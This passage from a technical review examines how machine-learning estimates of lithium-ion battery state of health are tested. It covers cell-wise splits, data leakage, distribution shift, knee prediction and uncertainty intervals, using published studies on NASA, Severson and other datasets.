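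The mean errors for each battery help explain the gap between the two tests. The model overestimated B0007 and B0018 by about 2.6 points on average and underestimated B0006 by about as much. In a random split, the model is trained on part of each battery's record and can learn these offsets. Le and Nguyen suggest collecting some initial data from each new battery to calibrate the model. The benefit would be limited, because subtracting each battery's mean error reduces the combined RMSE only from 4.69 to about 4.1. Most of the error comes from differences between batteries in how the features change with age.

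Le and Nguyen's data cast doubt on their view that their accuracy is sufficient for maintenance and that a 5% error is unlikely to delay a replacement at a threshold of 70 to 80%. The state of health of cell B0005 fell from 99.5% to 69.2% in 168 cycles, or about 0.18 points per cycle. At that rate, an estimate five points too high would delay replacement by about 28 cycles, a sixth of the test.

Errors can be small even under a cell-wise split. In *Comparative Analysis of ML and DL Models for Data-Driven SOH Estimation*, Madani, Hébert and colleagues (2025) grouped the data from 32 NASA cells by cell. Their best networks had an average RMSE of about 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points if SOH runs from 0 to 1, though about a third of the cells had higher errors. The procedure is somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the split once as grouped by cell and once as balanced by the course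 of degradation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* cites two further examples. Shen and colleagues reached an RMSE of 1.5% on whole cells held out from a set of 20, compared with 3.5% for a random forest. Greenbank and Howey repeated a cell-wise split 20 times and predicted capacity with a median RMSE of 0.83%, and 95% of the results were below 3.1%. Errors near one percentage point are therefore possible on unseen cells, but a random split cannot show that a model achieves them.

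### What four cells can and cannot show

The error on each left-out NASA battery was higher than in any of the random splits, which supports the conclusion that state of health is harder to predict for new batteries than for new cycles. However, the results from these four cells do not show how much harder. The four RMSE values average 4.6 points, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the average over similar batteries runs from about 2.3 to 6.9. Even that range assumes the four results are independent, although any two of the training sets share two batteries.

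The small training set may also explain part of the gap. Three batteries give a model few examples of how batteries differ, and a model trained on 30 might predict a new one more accurately. Le and Nguyen list the small training set among the likely causes, along with manufacturing differences and small differences in ageing conditions. *A standardized comparative framework for machine learning techniques* uses an even smaller training set from the same four cells, training on B0005 alone and testing on the other three.

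A test on four cells gives almost no information about rare failures, which matter most in safety-critical use. Suppose a model's error stayed below ten points on every test cell. With four cells, the true share of cells on which the error exceeds ten points could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. With 40 cells the limit is 7%, and with about 300 it falls to 1%. These figures assume that the test cells are a random sample of those in use. More cycles from the same four cells would not change the limit.

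The choice of test cells can affect the reported error as much as the number of cells. In Yao and Kowal's four-cell comparison, the error was largest on the most aged cell. They explain that the model had to extrapolate because the training cells had not aged as far, whereas the least aged cell's record lay entirely within the range covered by the training cells. Lim and See avoided this kind of accidental imbalance by sorting their 138 cells by the lowest SOH each had reached before dividing them into 110 for training, 14 for validation and 14 for testing. Their test therefore includes deeply aged cells, but it does not measure the model's error on a cell that ages further than any in training.

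### Features that reveal the test schedule

A model tested with a cell-wise split can still rely on a shortcut. Severson's cells lasted between 148 and 2,237 cycles, largely because the experimenters charged them differently. A feature that reveals the charging schedule therefore predicts a cell's lifetime even if it contains nothing about the cell's condition.

Geslin, van Vlijmen and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting the appropriate features in battery lifetime predictions*, tested how well this shortcut works. They trained models on 80% of the cells and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Always guessing the average lifetime of the training cells gave a mean error of 41.2%. A random forest given only the charger settings and no battery measurements had an error of 26.4%.

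They then compared features from the charging data, which reveal each cell's charging schedule, with features from the discharging data, which do not, because all cells were discharged in the same way. The model using charging features was as accurate with data from cycle 1 as with data from cycle 150. The model using discharging features was much worse at first and caught up only after more than 100 cycles, when the cells had begun to age differently.

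For a stricter test, Geslin and colleagues removed all cells with one charging schedule from the training data and predicted their lifetimes. Because these cells share a schedule, differences in their lifetimes come from the cells themselves. Five schedules had at least six cells each. Each schedule in the table gives a first charging current, the charge level at which the current changes, and a second current.

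| Schedule | Cells | Error with charging features | Error with discharging features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0C to 67%, then 4.0C | 6 | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| 5.6C to 19%, then 4.6C | 7 | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| 5.6C to 36%, then 4.3C | 8 | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| 5.3C to 54%, then 4.0C | 8 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| 4.8C throughout | 9 | 13.4% | 20.0% |

Across the five groups of identically treated cells, models using the charging features had an average error of 16.5%, and models using the discharging features 17.0%. On cells with mixed schedules, the same models had average errors of 14.8% and 20.8%. The advantage of the charging features almost disappears on identically treated cells, as Geslin and colleagues argue. But this result depends heavily on the first schedule, which had only six cells, and the charging features were still better in three of the five groups. Geslin and colleagues acknowledge that the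 dataset is not ideal for this purpose, and cite work showing that even a model with three parameters or fewer needs 9 to 13 identically treated cells.

Whether such features count as leakage depends on the use. A BMS can record how its vehicle has been charged, so a forecast can legitimately use that history. A factory screening out weak cells treats them all alike, so a model that has learned to recognise charging schedules does not help. Cycle number is a similar shortcut. It predicted SOH well for Yao and Kowal's cells, which were all treated the same way.

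### Leakage before and after training

Data preparation can also leak information about the test cells into the model. Suppose a cell's constant-current phase lasts 50 minutes when new and 30 at the end of its life, and a developer rescales these durations to run from 1 to 0. A reading of 40 minutes becomes 0.5, so the model's input shows that the duration is halfway to its end-of-life value. Nobody can calculate that input for a battery in use, because it depends on a measurement from the end of the battery's life. Smoothing a capacity curve by averaging over earlier and later cycles has a similar effect in a forecast, because each smoothed value depends partly on future measurements.

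Synthetic data can also introduce leakage between training and test sets. *MagBridge-Battery* (2026), a synthetic dataset, contains 600 simulated anomalies, each derived from a clean record. It includes a sound split and a deliberately leaky one, so that users can see how much leakage inflates measured performance. In the leaky split, 59 cells appear in more than one part of the data, and 292 anomalies are in a different part from the clean records they came from.

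When developers use test results to choose between versions of a model, information about the test cells leaks into the choice, and the reported error tends to be too low. If 20 versions all have a true RMSE of 3 points, and their measured values vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, the best of the 20 will on average appear to have an RMSE of about 2.1. The effect is smaller when the versions are tested on the same cells, because their measured errors tend to rise and fall together, but it is larger when the test set is small.

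*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effects of several kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets from many fields. Selection leakage, such as choosing a model by its test score, had the largest effect, and estimation leakage, such as calculating a scaling factor from all the data, had the smallest. The order may differ for batteries, where rescaling each cell by its own final value leaks much more information than using a common scaling factor. Leakage is also widespread outside battery research. Kapoor and Narayanan found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026).

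*Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) avoids these problems. It divides Severson's 124 cells into 41 for training, 43 for validation and 40 for testing. It calculates all scaling factors from the training cells, limits each input to measurements available at the time of the prediction, and uses the validation cells to choose between versions of the model. The test cells come from a later batch with different charging schedules, so the test also measures how well the model handles unfamiliar charging conditions.

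### From unseen cycles to batteries in use

Tests differ in how much the held-out data have in common with the training data. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What is new in the test | What a low error supports |
|---|---|
| Cycles | The model can fill gaps in the record of a cell whose capacity is measured often |
| Cells | It works on other cells of the same type, treated in the same way |
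| Charging or discharging protocols | It works when the same type of cell is used differently |
| Temperatures | It works in climates missing from the training data |
| Chemistries | It has learned signs of ageing that different materials share |
| Laboratories | Its accuracy does not depend on one laboratory's equipment and procedures |
| Field use | It works on packs with irregular use and ordinary sensors |

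Each result supports a claim only about the change that was tested. A model that is accurate for a new chemistry at 25 °C may still fail below 0 °C. Data from another laboratory usually differ in several respects at once, so success on them is strong evidence that the model generalizes, but failure does not show which difference caused it.

Testing on later cycles of the same cells is hard to place in this order, because the model was trained on those cells but only at a younger age. When Le and Nguyen trained on early cycles and tested on late ones, R² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

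*Trustworthy Machine Learning and Mathematical Modelling for Lithium-Ion Battery State-of-Health Estimation* compares the errors reported under different tests, using only studies that described their split and errors clearly enough:

| Test | Studies | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Random cycles | 1 | 0.58 to 0.68% |
| Later cycles of the same cells | 1 | 1.02 to 4.80% |
| Whole cells left out | 3 | 0.83 to 1.50% |
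| Changed conditions | 4 | 1.47 to 3.57% |
| Another dataset | 2 | 1.85 to 3.37% |

The studies used different cells and models, so the differences in reported error are not due to the tests alone. The survey chose the 11 studies for their clarity, so they do not show how common each test is. The survey does report that few studies test models under conditions that resemble real deployment.

Sylvestrin, Maciel and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Electric Batteries' State-of-Health (SoH) Estimation*, reviewed 534 papers published since 2018. Public datasets appeared in 60% of them, and NASA's repository accounted for about half of the public data. A study that uses only the four popular NASA cells can test a model on cycles or cells it wasn't trained on, but not on new temperatures or chemistries, because all four cells have the same chemistry and were aged at room temperature.

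Splitting data by cell is becoming more common. *Quantum-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks via Variational Quantum Gating* (2026) splits by cell for three chemistries, explicitly to avoid interpolation within a cell. But a stricter split leaves fewer independent cases, as Cang and Sun point out for biological data. Madani and colleagues used 32 cells, which NASA tested at only three temperatures. Their data therefore provide 32 cases for a claim about new cells but three for a claim about new temperatures.

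## Error on cells and conditions absent from the training data

Testing a model on whole cells held out of training shows whether it works on new batteries of the same type under similar use. In a vehicle or aircraft, however, the manufacturer may change cell supplier, the climate may be colder than in the training data, and the load will not resemble a laboratory schedule. Researchers call such differences distribution shift, and how much they reduce forecast accuracy depends on what has changed.

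### New inputs and changed links

Let x be a model's inputs, such as the features of a charging curve, and let y be SOH. In a given dataset, p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y | x) is the distribution of SOH for a given input. Covariate shift changes only p(x), while concept shift changes p(y | x).

Suppose developers train a model on cells whose constant-current charging phase lasts 40 to 50 minutes, and SOH falls linearly from 100% at 50 minutes to 90% at 40 minutes. An older cell with a 35-minute phase is a case of covariate shift. If the same relationship holds, its SOH is 85%, and a linear model predicts this correctly. A random forest averages the SOH values of its training cells, so its prediction is at least 90%, which is at least five points too high.

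Suppose the training cells aged mainly through growth of the surface film on the negative electrode, which also raises resistance. A cell often charged in the cold may instead lose lithium through plating. If its resistance rises less for the same loss of capacity, a phase of 45 minutes might mean an SOH of 90%, not the 95% it meant for the training cells. This concept shift is harder to notice because the input lies well inside the training range. Input checks would not detect it, and only a capacity measurement would reveal the five-point overestimate.

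The choice of inputs partly determines which kind of shift occurs. Cold raises resistance and shortens the constant-current phase of charging, even in a healthy cell. If a model does not take temperature as an input, the same phase duration corresponds to a different SOH in the cold. If it does, a cold charge is a new combination of inputs, which more training data from cold conditions can cover.

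### A simulated change of cells and currents

Filgueira da Silva and colleagues used simulated cells, in which they could control every difference, to measure the effect of a shift. They modelled a 30 Ah cell with graphite negative and nickel manganese cobalt positive electrodes, and varied the proportion of active material in both electrodes from cell to cell to imitate manufacturing variation. These proportions stayed within about 5% of the nominal values in the source cells, but fell outside that range in some of the target cells. They simulated full charges and discharges of every cell at 25 °C, with new currents chosen at random after every 1,000 Ah of throughput.

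| Batch | Domain | Possible currents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | 3C, 4C, 5C |
| 2 | Target | 1C, 2C, 3C |
| 3 | Source | C/3, C/2, 1C, 2C, 3C, 4C, 5C |
| 4 | Source | C/3, C/2, 1C |

Their LSTM forecasts each SOH value from the previous ten values and the currents. They assumed that the target cells' SOH is known only for the first 20,000 Ah of throughput, or several hundred full cycles. After that, only the currents are available, so the network presumably has to use its own forecasts as inputs. Errors can then build up, which would explain why they grow far larger than the tiny one-step error of a last-value forecast.

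| Version of the network | Source RMSE | Source R² | Target RMSE | Target R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source cells only | 0.083% | 0.999 | 1.637% | 0.833 |
| Fine-tuned on early target data | 0.084% | 0.999 | 1.591% | 0.843 |
| Trained with domain alignment | 0.085% | 0.999 | 0.781% | 0.962 |

Without adaptation, the RMSE was 1.637% on the target cells, about 20 times the 0.083% on the held-out source cells. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues describe the held-out source cells as an "unseen environment". The network had not trained on those cells, but their electrode proportions came from the same distributions as those of the training cells, and their currents came from the same sets. The 0.083% is therefore the error on new cells in conditions like those in training, although the label could lead readers to expect the same error after a change of use.

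All three target currents also occur in batch 3, so the target conditions are new only in being restricted to those currents and in some of the electrode proportions. The same equations govern ageing in every batch. But the network does not receive the electrode proportions, which can make two cells with the same SOH history and currents age differently. The change therefore looks like concept shift when only the network's inputs are considered.

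Real cells would probably be harder to predict. The simulation includes growth of the surface film and loss of active material but omits lithium plating, which is a particular danger at currents of up to 5C, so it cannot produce a knee caused by plating. Temperature is constant, and the currents and SOH values contain no sensor noise. An RMSE of 0.083% is possible only because the simulated SOH is exact, unlike a measured capacity. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues plan to test the method on measured data next.

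### Matching the features of two domains

Domain alignment is the adaptation that halved the target error. The network's first layers turn each input sequence into a list of numbers z, the latent features, and the last layers calculate SOH from z. If target cells produce values of z that source cells never produced, the last layers have to extrapolate. Alignment trains the first layers to produce similar distributions of z for source and target cells.

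The measure of similarity is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For n_s source samples and n_t target samples,

MMD² = (1/n_s²) Σ k(z_s, z_s′) + (1/n_t²) Σ k(z_t, z_t′) − (2/(n_s n_t)) Σ k(z_s, z_t)

with k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²).

The sums run over all pairs. The function k is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, over a distance set by σ. The formula adds the average similarity within each domain and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If σ = 1, the source features are 0 and 1, and the target features are 2 and 3, then the average similarity is 0.80 within each domain and 0.22 between them, so MMD² is about 1.16. If the target features were also 0 and 1, MMD² would be zero.

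During training, the network minimises

total loss = squared SOH error on source cells + λ × discrepancy.

This expression contains no target SOH, but the weight λ must still be chosen, and tuning it on the target cells would leak information about them. Filgueira da Silva and colleagues instead held out each source batch in turn as a stand-in for the target and chose the λ with the lowest average error. This gave λ = 0.236. A search that used the target labels found a best value of λ = 0.192, with only slightly lower error.

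In fine-tuning, developers train a network on source cells, then continue training some of its layers on labelled target data. In this study, Filgueira da Silva and colleagues retrained the last layer, which reduced the error by less than 3%. They attribute the small improvement to the small number of target labels. Those labels also all came from early in the target cells' lives, before they had diverged far from the source cells.

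The alignment formula contains no SOH values, so it makes the two sets of features similar as a whole whether or not the two sets of batteries are equally healthy. Suppose the source cells run from 100% SOH down to 80%, with charging phases of 50 down to 30 minutes, and the target cells are all nearly new, at 95 to 100% and 45 to 50 minutes. Perfect alignment stretches the target features over the whole source range, and the model assigns an SOH of 80% to a cell at 95%. The opposite case, in which most of the laboratory data come from young cells and the fleet is worn, is more dangerous because alignment makes worn packs resemble young ones.

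The simulated study largely avoids this problem because both domains follow cells from new. Even when the cells are equally healthy, alignment can give a cell with lithium plating the same features as one with a thick surface film, hiding an important difference between them. Alignment also requires data from the target domain in advance, which an operator with the first vehicle of a new model does not have.

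### Transfer between measured datasets

An unadapted model can fail badly on measured data. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous End-to-End SOH Prediction Services for Battery Systems*, used 386 cells from four public datasets, including Severson's. Their network converts the current, voltage and state of charge during each charge into features. A second module summarises the features of successive cycles and learns to distinguish the features of the cycles that follow from those of other samples. This contrastive task is meant to teach the network how a cell ages, so that it depends less on hand-made features.

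On held-out cells from the same dataset, the best version of the network for each dataset had an RMSE of 0.0011 to 0.0144 on the 0–1 scale, or 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points. When Wen and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on a very different one, the RMSE exceeded 0.39, or 39 points. Always guessing 90% for cells spread evenly between 80 and 100% would give an RMSE of only about 6 points, so the network's output was useless as an estimate of SOH.

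Adding one or two target batteries to the training data removed most of this error. Fine-tuning the feature extractor on them cut the error by one to two orders of magnitude. Joint training on source and target batteries worked most reliably, with an RMSE below 0.012 for all six pairs of datasets. This helps a manufacturer that can age two cells of a new type before launch. But the remaining test cells are then new cells in conditions already covered in training, so the 0.012 figure does not apply to a later change of supplier or climate.

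Su, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Data sufficiency for transferable lithium-ion battery periodical SOH estimation under resource constraints*, examined how much target data fine-tuning needs, using 310 cells from seven datasets, with changes in temperature, charging or discharging current and cut-off voltage. An LSTM fine-tuned on the early cycles of the target cells reached a median percentage error of about 1%. The early data it needed ranged from 1.2% of a cell's life in the CALCE data to 8% in Severson's.

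This seems to contradict the simulated study, where fine-tuning on early data hardly helped. The results probably differ because the two networks receive different inputs. The LSTM of Su and colleagues receives features of the target cell's charging curves throughout the cell's life, so it estimates present health from fresh measurements, while the network of Filgueira da Silva and colleagues has to forecast without them.

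Su and colleagues also scored each feature's predictive capability (its correlation with capacity) and transferability (one minus the distance between its distributions in the two domains). Features measured at low charging current correlated better with capacity but transferred less well than those measured at high current. For one group of voltage features, the average correlation fell from 0.92 at low current to 0.63 at high current, while transferability rose from 0.85 to 0.95. A developer who selects features for their correlation with capacity on one dataset will therefore tend to pick those that transfer less well. Transferability was high for about the first 80 cycles and then declined as the cells diverged, so early results may overstate how well a model transfers.

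Most of these transfers went from harsher to gentler use, for example from 55 °C to 25 °C or from charging at 6C to 4C. This is useful to a manufacturer who runs accelerated tests, but an operator also needs to know what happens when use becomes harsher. Su and colleagues caution that existing datasets may lack extreme ageing mechanisms.

Even a moderate shift in operating conditions within one dataset can increase error. In the master's thesis *Transfer Learning for Battery Health Prediction under Varying Operating Conditions*, Xia (2026) estimated SOH for cells that differed in charging current, discharging current and depth of discharge. A linear model had an MAE of 1.6 points on unused records from a single cell. In the cross-condition test on 45 held-out cells, the MAE was 4.9 points for the linear model and 6.3 for a neural network. The linear model's error ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 points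 across cells, and the network's from 3.0 to 10.4. Xia considers this shift mild because most records come from early ageing, when the groups still behave alike. An average error of five points would still be too large for judging whether a cell has reached a replacement threshold.

A transferred model sometimes ranks batteries correctly but gets the scale wrong. In *Safe-Calibrated TCN–Transformer Transfer Learning for Reliable Battery SoH Estimation*, Nyachionjeka and Bayoumi (2026) trained a network on four widely used NASA cells and adapted it to what they call field-like records from periodic check-ups. On a separate series of such records, its RMSE was 5.0 points. The estimates correctly fell as the battery aged, but part of the SOH range was compressed. They then fitted a correction that can stretch or compress the scale but never reverses the order of two estimates, which halved the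 RMSE to 2.5 points. Such a correction takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it needs reference measurements from the target domain and cannot repair estimates that put batteries in the wrong order.

### Transfer between flight profiles

Aircraft batteries must supply high power at take-off and at landing, when they are nearly empty. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Transfer Learning-Based State-of-Health Monitoring*, used measurements on ten cells that followed the load of an electric aircraft with vertical take-off. In the standard profile, each cell delivered 54 watts at take-off and landing and 16 watts during an 800-second cruise. Other profiles changed the temperature, cruise time, power or charging method.

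Liu and colleagues tested 20 transfers from one cell to another, 18 between different profiles. Each method received the source cell's data, 20 labelled cycles from the start of the target cell's life and 20 unlabelled ones. The input was the discharge voltage. Their new method builds a small network one node at a time, adding nodes that reduce the error on the labelled target cycles while keeping source and target features close. Its RMSE averaged 0.61% and was 1.40% in the worst case.

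An older method, which also uses the maximum mean discrepancy, had an average RMSE of 3.75% and did worse than guessing the average SOH, with a negative R², in seven of the 20 transfers. The results follow a pattern:

| Difference from the standard profile | Standard to changed | Changed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lower power throughout | 6.55%, R² negative | 17.73%, R² negative |
| Longer cruise | 9.95%, R² negative | 7.43%, R² negative |
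| Charging stopped at 4.0 instead of 4.2 volts | 7.30%, R² negative | 8.34%, R² negative |
| 30 °C instead of 25 °C | 2.93%, R² 0.27 | 2.93%, R² negative |
| 20 °C instead of 25 °C | 0.74%, R² 0.91 | 0.63%, R² 0.89 |
| Charging at 0.5C instead of 1C | 1.38%, R² 0.81 | 0.94%, R² 0.75 |

The method still worked when the charging current changed, but it failed when the flight or the final charging voltage changed. Those changes alter the discharge voltage directly, regardless of the cell's health, so a model that uses only this voltage can overestimate a battery's health when the flight is easier. Switching a drone from short to long missions is a change of this kind.

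The comparison with the other methods should be treated with caution. For the transfer from lower power to the standard profile, Liu and colleagues report an RMSE of 12.00% and an R² of 0.71 for a fine-tuned convolutional network, and 0.92% and 0.73 for their own method. On the same target cell, two methods with nearly the same R² should have nearly the same RMSE, so at least one of the convolutional network's figures must be wrong or refer to different data. The test set also contained the 20 labelled cycles, though these are a small part of a record of more than 500 missions.

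### Why the past may not reveal a knee

A knee can make a good forecast dangerously wrong even if the owner keeps using the battery in the same way. Proposed causes include lithium plating, the loss of spare negative-electrode material, the exhaustion of electrolyte or of the additives that protect the electrodes, and rising resistance that makes the cell reach its lower voltage limit early. Each involves a depletion or buildup that has little effect on capacity until it crosses a threshold.

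In a simplified cell, capacity equals either the available lithium or the room for lithium in the negative electrode, whichever is smaller. Cells A and B both start with 100 units of lithium and room for 120, and both lose 0.01 units of lithium per cycle. Cell A also loses 0.04 units of room per cycle, while cell B loses 0.02.

| Cycle | SOH of cell A | SOH of cell B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
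| 600 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 667 | 93.3% (knee) | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Up to cycle 667 the two SOH records are identical, so any forecast based only on past SOH and currents must predict the same SOH for both cells. By cycle 1,000 the cells differ by ten points, and the forecast is wrong by at least five points for one or both of them. A larger network would not help. The missing information may be in the voltage curve, which changes as the electrode loses material, but a model can use it only if its training cells aged the same way.

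Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations across heterogeneous battery datasets*, located knees in the capacity curves of 172 cells by finding the sharpest bend and the best fit with two straight lines. Cells with later knees tended to reach 80% SOH later, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In 23 cells, however, the knee came when SOH crossed 80% or afterward. When the search used only the data up to that crossing, the correlation fell to 0.50. Much of the apparent link between knee and end of life therefore depends on measurements that an operator would not yet have when making a decision.

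Locating a knee also requires precise, frequent measurements. Random noise of half a percentage point in SOH shifted the detected knee by a median of 81 equivalent full cycles, a unit that counts partial cycles by the charge they move. When the procedure used only every fourth measurement, it found a knee in 33% of cases. A vehicle with one capacity test a year would provide far fewer measurements than the laboratory did.

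Pregowska and Marynowicz then predicted when each cell would reach 80% SOH from its first 5, 10 or 20 capacity records. They excluded the test cells' protocols from the training data. The table gives the mean absolute error in equivalent full cycles. The median lifetime in this dataset was 576 of these cycles.

| Records used | Cells | Median lifetime for the protocol category | Straight line through the records | Neural network | Corrected network blended with the median |
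|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 237 | 117 | 190 | 319 | 114 |
| 10 | 167 | 116 | 124 | 177 | 108 |
| 20 | 44 | 125 | 212 | 131 | 113 |

Neither the straight line nor the unaided network beat the median, which does not depend on the individual cell's condition. The blend did slightly better than the median, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 records, the straight line predicted lifetimes that were on average 200 cycles too long, as expected if fade accelerates after the last record. Many cells fell below 80% before they had 10 or 20 records, so the table's rows cover different cells and do not show the effect of extra data on the same cells.

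### Physics-informed, operator-based and pre-trained models

Physics-informed models, one of several newer kinds meant to generalise better, add known laws of ageing to the training, for example by penalising forecasts in which health improves. This can rule out physically impossible forecasts, but not the many wrong ones that are possible. A law of film growth does not help with a cell that has started to plate lithium. The network of Pregowska and Marynowicz could never forecast a rise in SOH, but with five records it still predicted lifetimes 316 cycles too short on average. In Lim and See's tests, physical constraints increased the error among the oldest cells.

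Wen and colleagues compared their own network with a physics-informed network, but only on held-out cells within each dataset. The physics-informed network had an RMSE of 1.0 to 1.4 points. It matched the best version of their network, at 1.44 points, on the dataset with the widest range of chemistries and temperatures, and was clearly worse on the other three. These results do not show how the two would rank if conditions changed.

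Operator networks take the conditions of use as explicit inputs. *ONET* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines one network that processes a 0.2-volt piece of the charging curve with another that receives its start and end voltage, the charging current, the temperature and the cell chemistry. On 121 cells of two chemistries, aged at 25, 35 and 45 °C, the MAE was 0.438%. Hu and colleagues tested on cells absent from training, but they split the cells within each combination of conditions, so every test condition also occurred in training. They say that their claim of robustness covers only this range of conditions. Leaving all the cells aged at 45 °C out of training would have been a harder test, and their data would allow it.

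In a test of sensor errors, adding noise about 3% as strong as the signal raised the RMSE from 0.6 to 3.1 points and lowered R² from 0.99 to 0.78. A model can therefore become much less accurate, even in familiar conditions, if a vehicle's sensors are noisier than the laboratory's.

Large pre-trained models could in principle help most with covariate shift, because wide training data leave fewer inputs unfamiliar, but there is little evidence of this so far. NEMO's pre-trained estimator stayed accurate on a driving profile after training at constant current, but the SOH values in that test probably spanned only about five points. For concept shift, more data help only if they include the relevant ageing mechanism and corresponding capacity measurements. Pre-training also makes it harder to test a model on unseen cells. Researchers reuse the same few public datasets, so a model pre-trained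 on most of them may already have been trained on the cells that a later study presents as new.

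## How a model attaches an uncertainty interval to its estimate

An average error does not show how far to trust an individual estimate, so many models return a range with each one, such as 83 to 87% for an estimate of 85%. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, often 90 or 95%. *Probabilistic machine learning for battery health diagnostics and prognostics* (Thelen, Huan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty, which a model reports with each estimate, from error, which is unknown until someone measures the capacity. An interval helps with safety only if it tends to be wide where the error is large.

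### Noise and ignorance

Suppose two cells of the same type give identical readings during a charge, but one has a state of health of 89% and the other 91%. A model that receives only those readings must return the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from sensor noise and from differences between cells that the readings do not show. More data of the same kind can measure this uncertainty more precisely but will not remove it. Thelen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 cells cycled under identical conditions had lifetimes that differed by up to a few hundred cycles.

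Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can reduce. Thelen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cells at 25 to 50 °C and then used at −20 °C. The model would greatly overestimate capacity because its training data don't show how much capacity falls in the cold. Testing some cells at low temperature would reduce this uncertainty.

The boundary between the two parts of the uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. If an approaching knee shows only in the voltage curve, it is noise to a model that receives only past SOH, but a model that also receives the curve may learn to recognise it. In practice, most methods report one combined uncertainty, and Thelen and colleagues consider the two parts difficult to quantify separately.

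### Intervals from a spread of possible answers

A Gaussian process takes training inputs with their SOH values and a kernel, a function that states how similar the SOH of two cells should be given the distance between their inputs. It returns a mean and a variance for each new input. With a single training example, the variance at distance d from it is

variance = s² + n² − k² / (s² + n²), where k = s² exp(−d² / 2l²).

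Here s is how much SOH varies overall, n is the measurement noise, and l is the distance over which SOH stays similar. Suppose s is 5 points, n is 0.5 points and l is 10 minutes, and the training example is a charge with a 50-minute constant-current phase.

| Constant-current phase of the new charge | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.7 | ± 1.4 |
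| 40 minutes | 4.0 | ± 7.9 |
| 20 minutes | 5.0 | ± 9.8 |

The method's main attraction is that the interval widens as the input becomes less similar to the training data, but it stops widening at about ±9.8 points. The formula contains no SOH value, so once the developers have set s, n and l, the width depends only on the inputs and not on how well the estimates fit. The method also assumes that the kernel is right and that errors follow a symmetric bell curve, and it becomes slow on large datasets.

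An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task. Developers start several neural networks from different random values, or train each decision tree of a random forest on a different random sample of the data. In the usual neural-network version, each network returns a mean and a variance, and developers combine them as

total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means.

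If four networks estimate 88, 89, 91 and 92%, each with a standard deviation of one point, the combined estimate is 90%. Its variance is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, where 1 is the variance due to noise and 2.5 is the variance among the four estimates, which represents lack of knowledge. This gives a 95% interval of 86.3 to 93.7%. The method assumes that the networks' estimates differ where they are wrong, but networks trained on the same cells can all make the same mistake. Thelen and colleagues point out that if every random training sample includes some cells from each test condition, the spread doesn't include uncertainty about new conditions.

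Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers who leave dropout on afterwards can run the network 50 times on the same charge and get 50 slightly different estimates, whose spread serves as the uncertainty. This spread covers only uncertainty about the network's parameters, so developers have to add the noise separately. The spread also depends on how much of the network they switch off, which they choose for other reasons. Thelen and colleagues warn that most battery studies of this kind do not state the assumptions behind dropout.

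Whether an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout gives better intervals varies from task to task. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares them on models of a car bumper beam. Intervals extending two standard deviations either side of the estimate should contain about 95% of the true values. The ten-network ensemble's intervals contained 42.2% and the dropout model's contained all of them, although the ensemble had the smaller average error (2.89% compared with 4.50%). But in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) could not find a dropout model with acceptable coverage for four of eight standard datasets.

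### Intervals from quantiles and from past errors

Quantile regression trains a model to return the limits of the interval directly. The 5% quantile is the value that the true SOH falls below 5% of the time. To estimate the quantile τ, developers replace the usual squared error with the pinball loss:

- τ × (y − ŷ) if the estimate ŷ is at or below the true value y;
- (1 − τ) × (ŷ − y) if the estimate is above it.

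With τ = 0.05, an estimate one point too high adds 0.95 to the loss and an estimate one point too low adds 0.05, so training pushes the output down. Let F be the share of true values below the output ŷ. Raising ŷ slightly adds (1 − τ) to the loss for each of these values and subtracts τ for each of the others. The net change is F(1 − τ) − (1 − F)τ = F − τ, so the output stops moving when F equals τ. The outputs for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 form a 90% interval, which can be lopsided and can vary in width from battery to battery. The method does not assume a bell curve, but it needs enough training data near each input to locate the rare values, and it does not guarantee coverage on a finite dataset.

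Split conformal prediction sets the width from errors that the model has already made. It works with any trained model and needs a calibration set, which is a group of measurements kept out of training. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, describe the steps. Developers run the model on the n calibration measurements, sort the absolute errors and take the one in position

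(n + 1) × (stated probability), rounded up.

With 99 errors and a stated probability of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 percentage points, an estimate of 85% gets an interval of 82.6% to 87.4%. When the new battery's error is ranked by size with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no larger than the half-width. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new errors would not change their joint distribution. A change in how the batteries are used can break this assumption.

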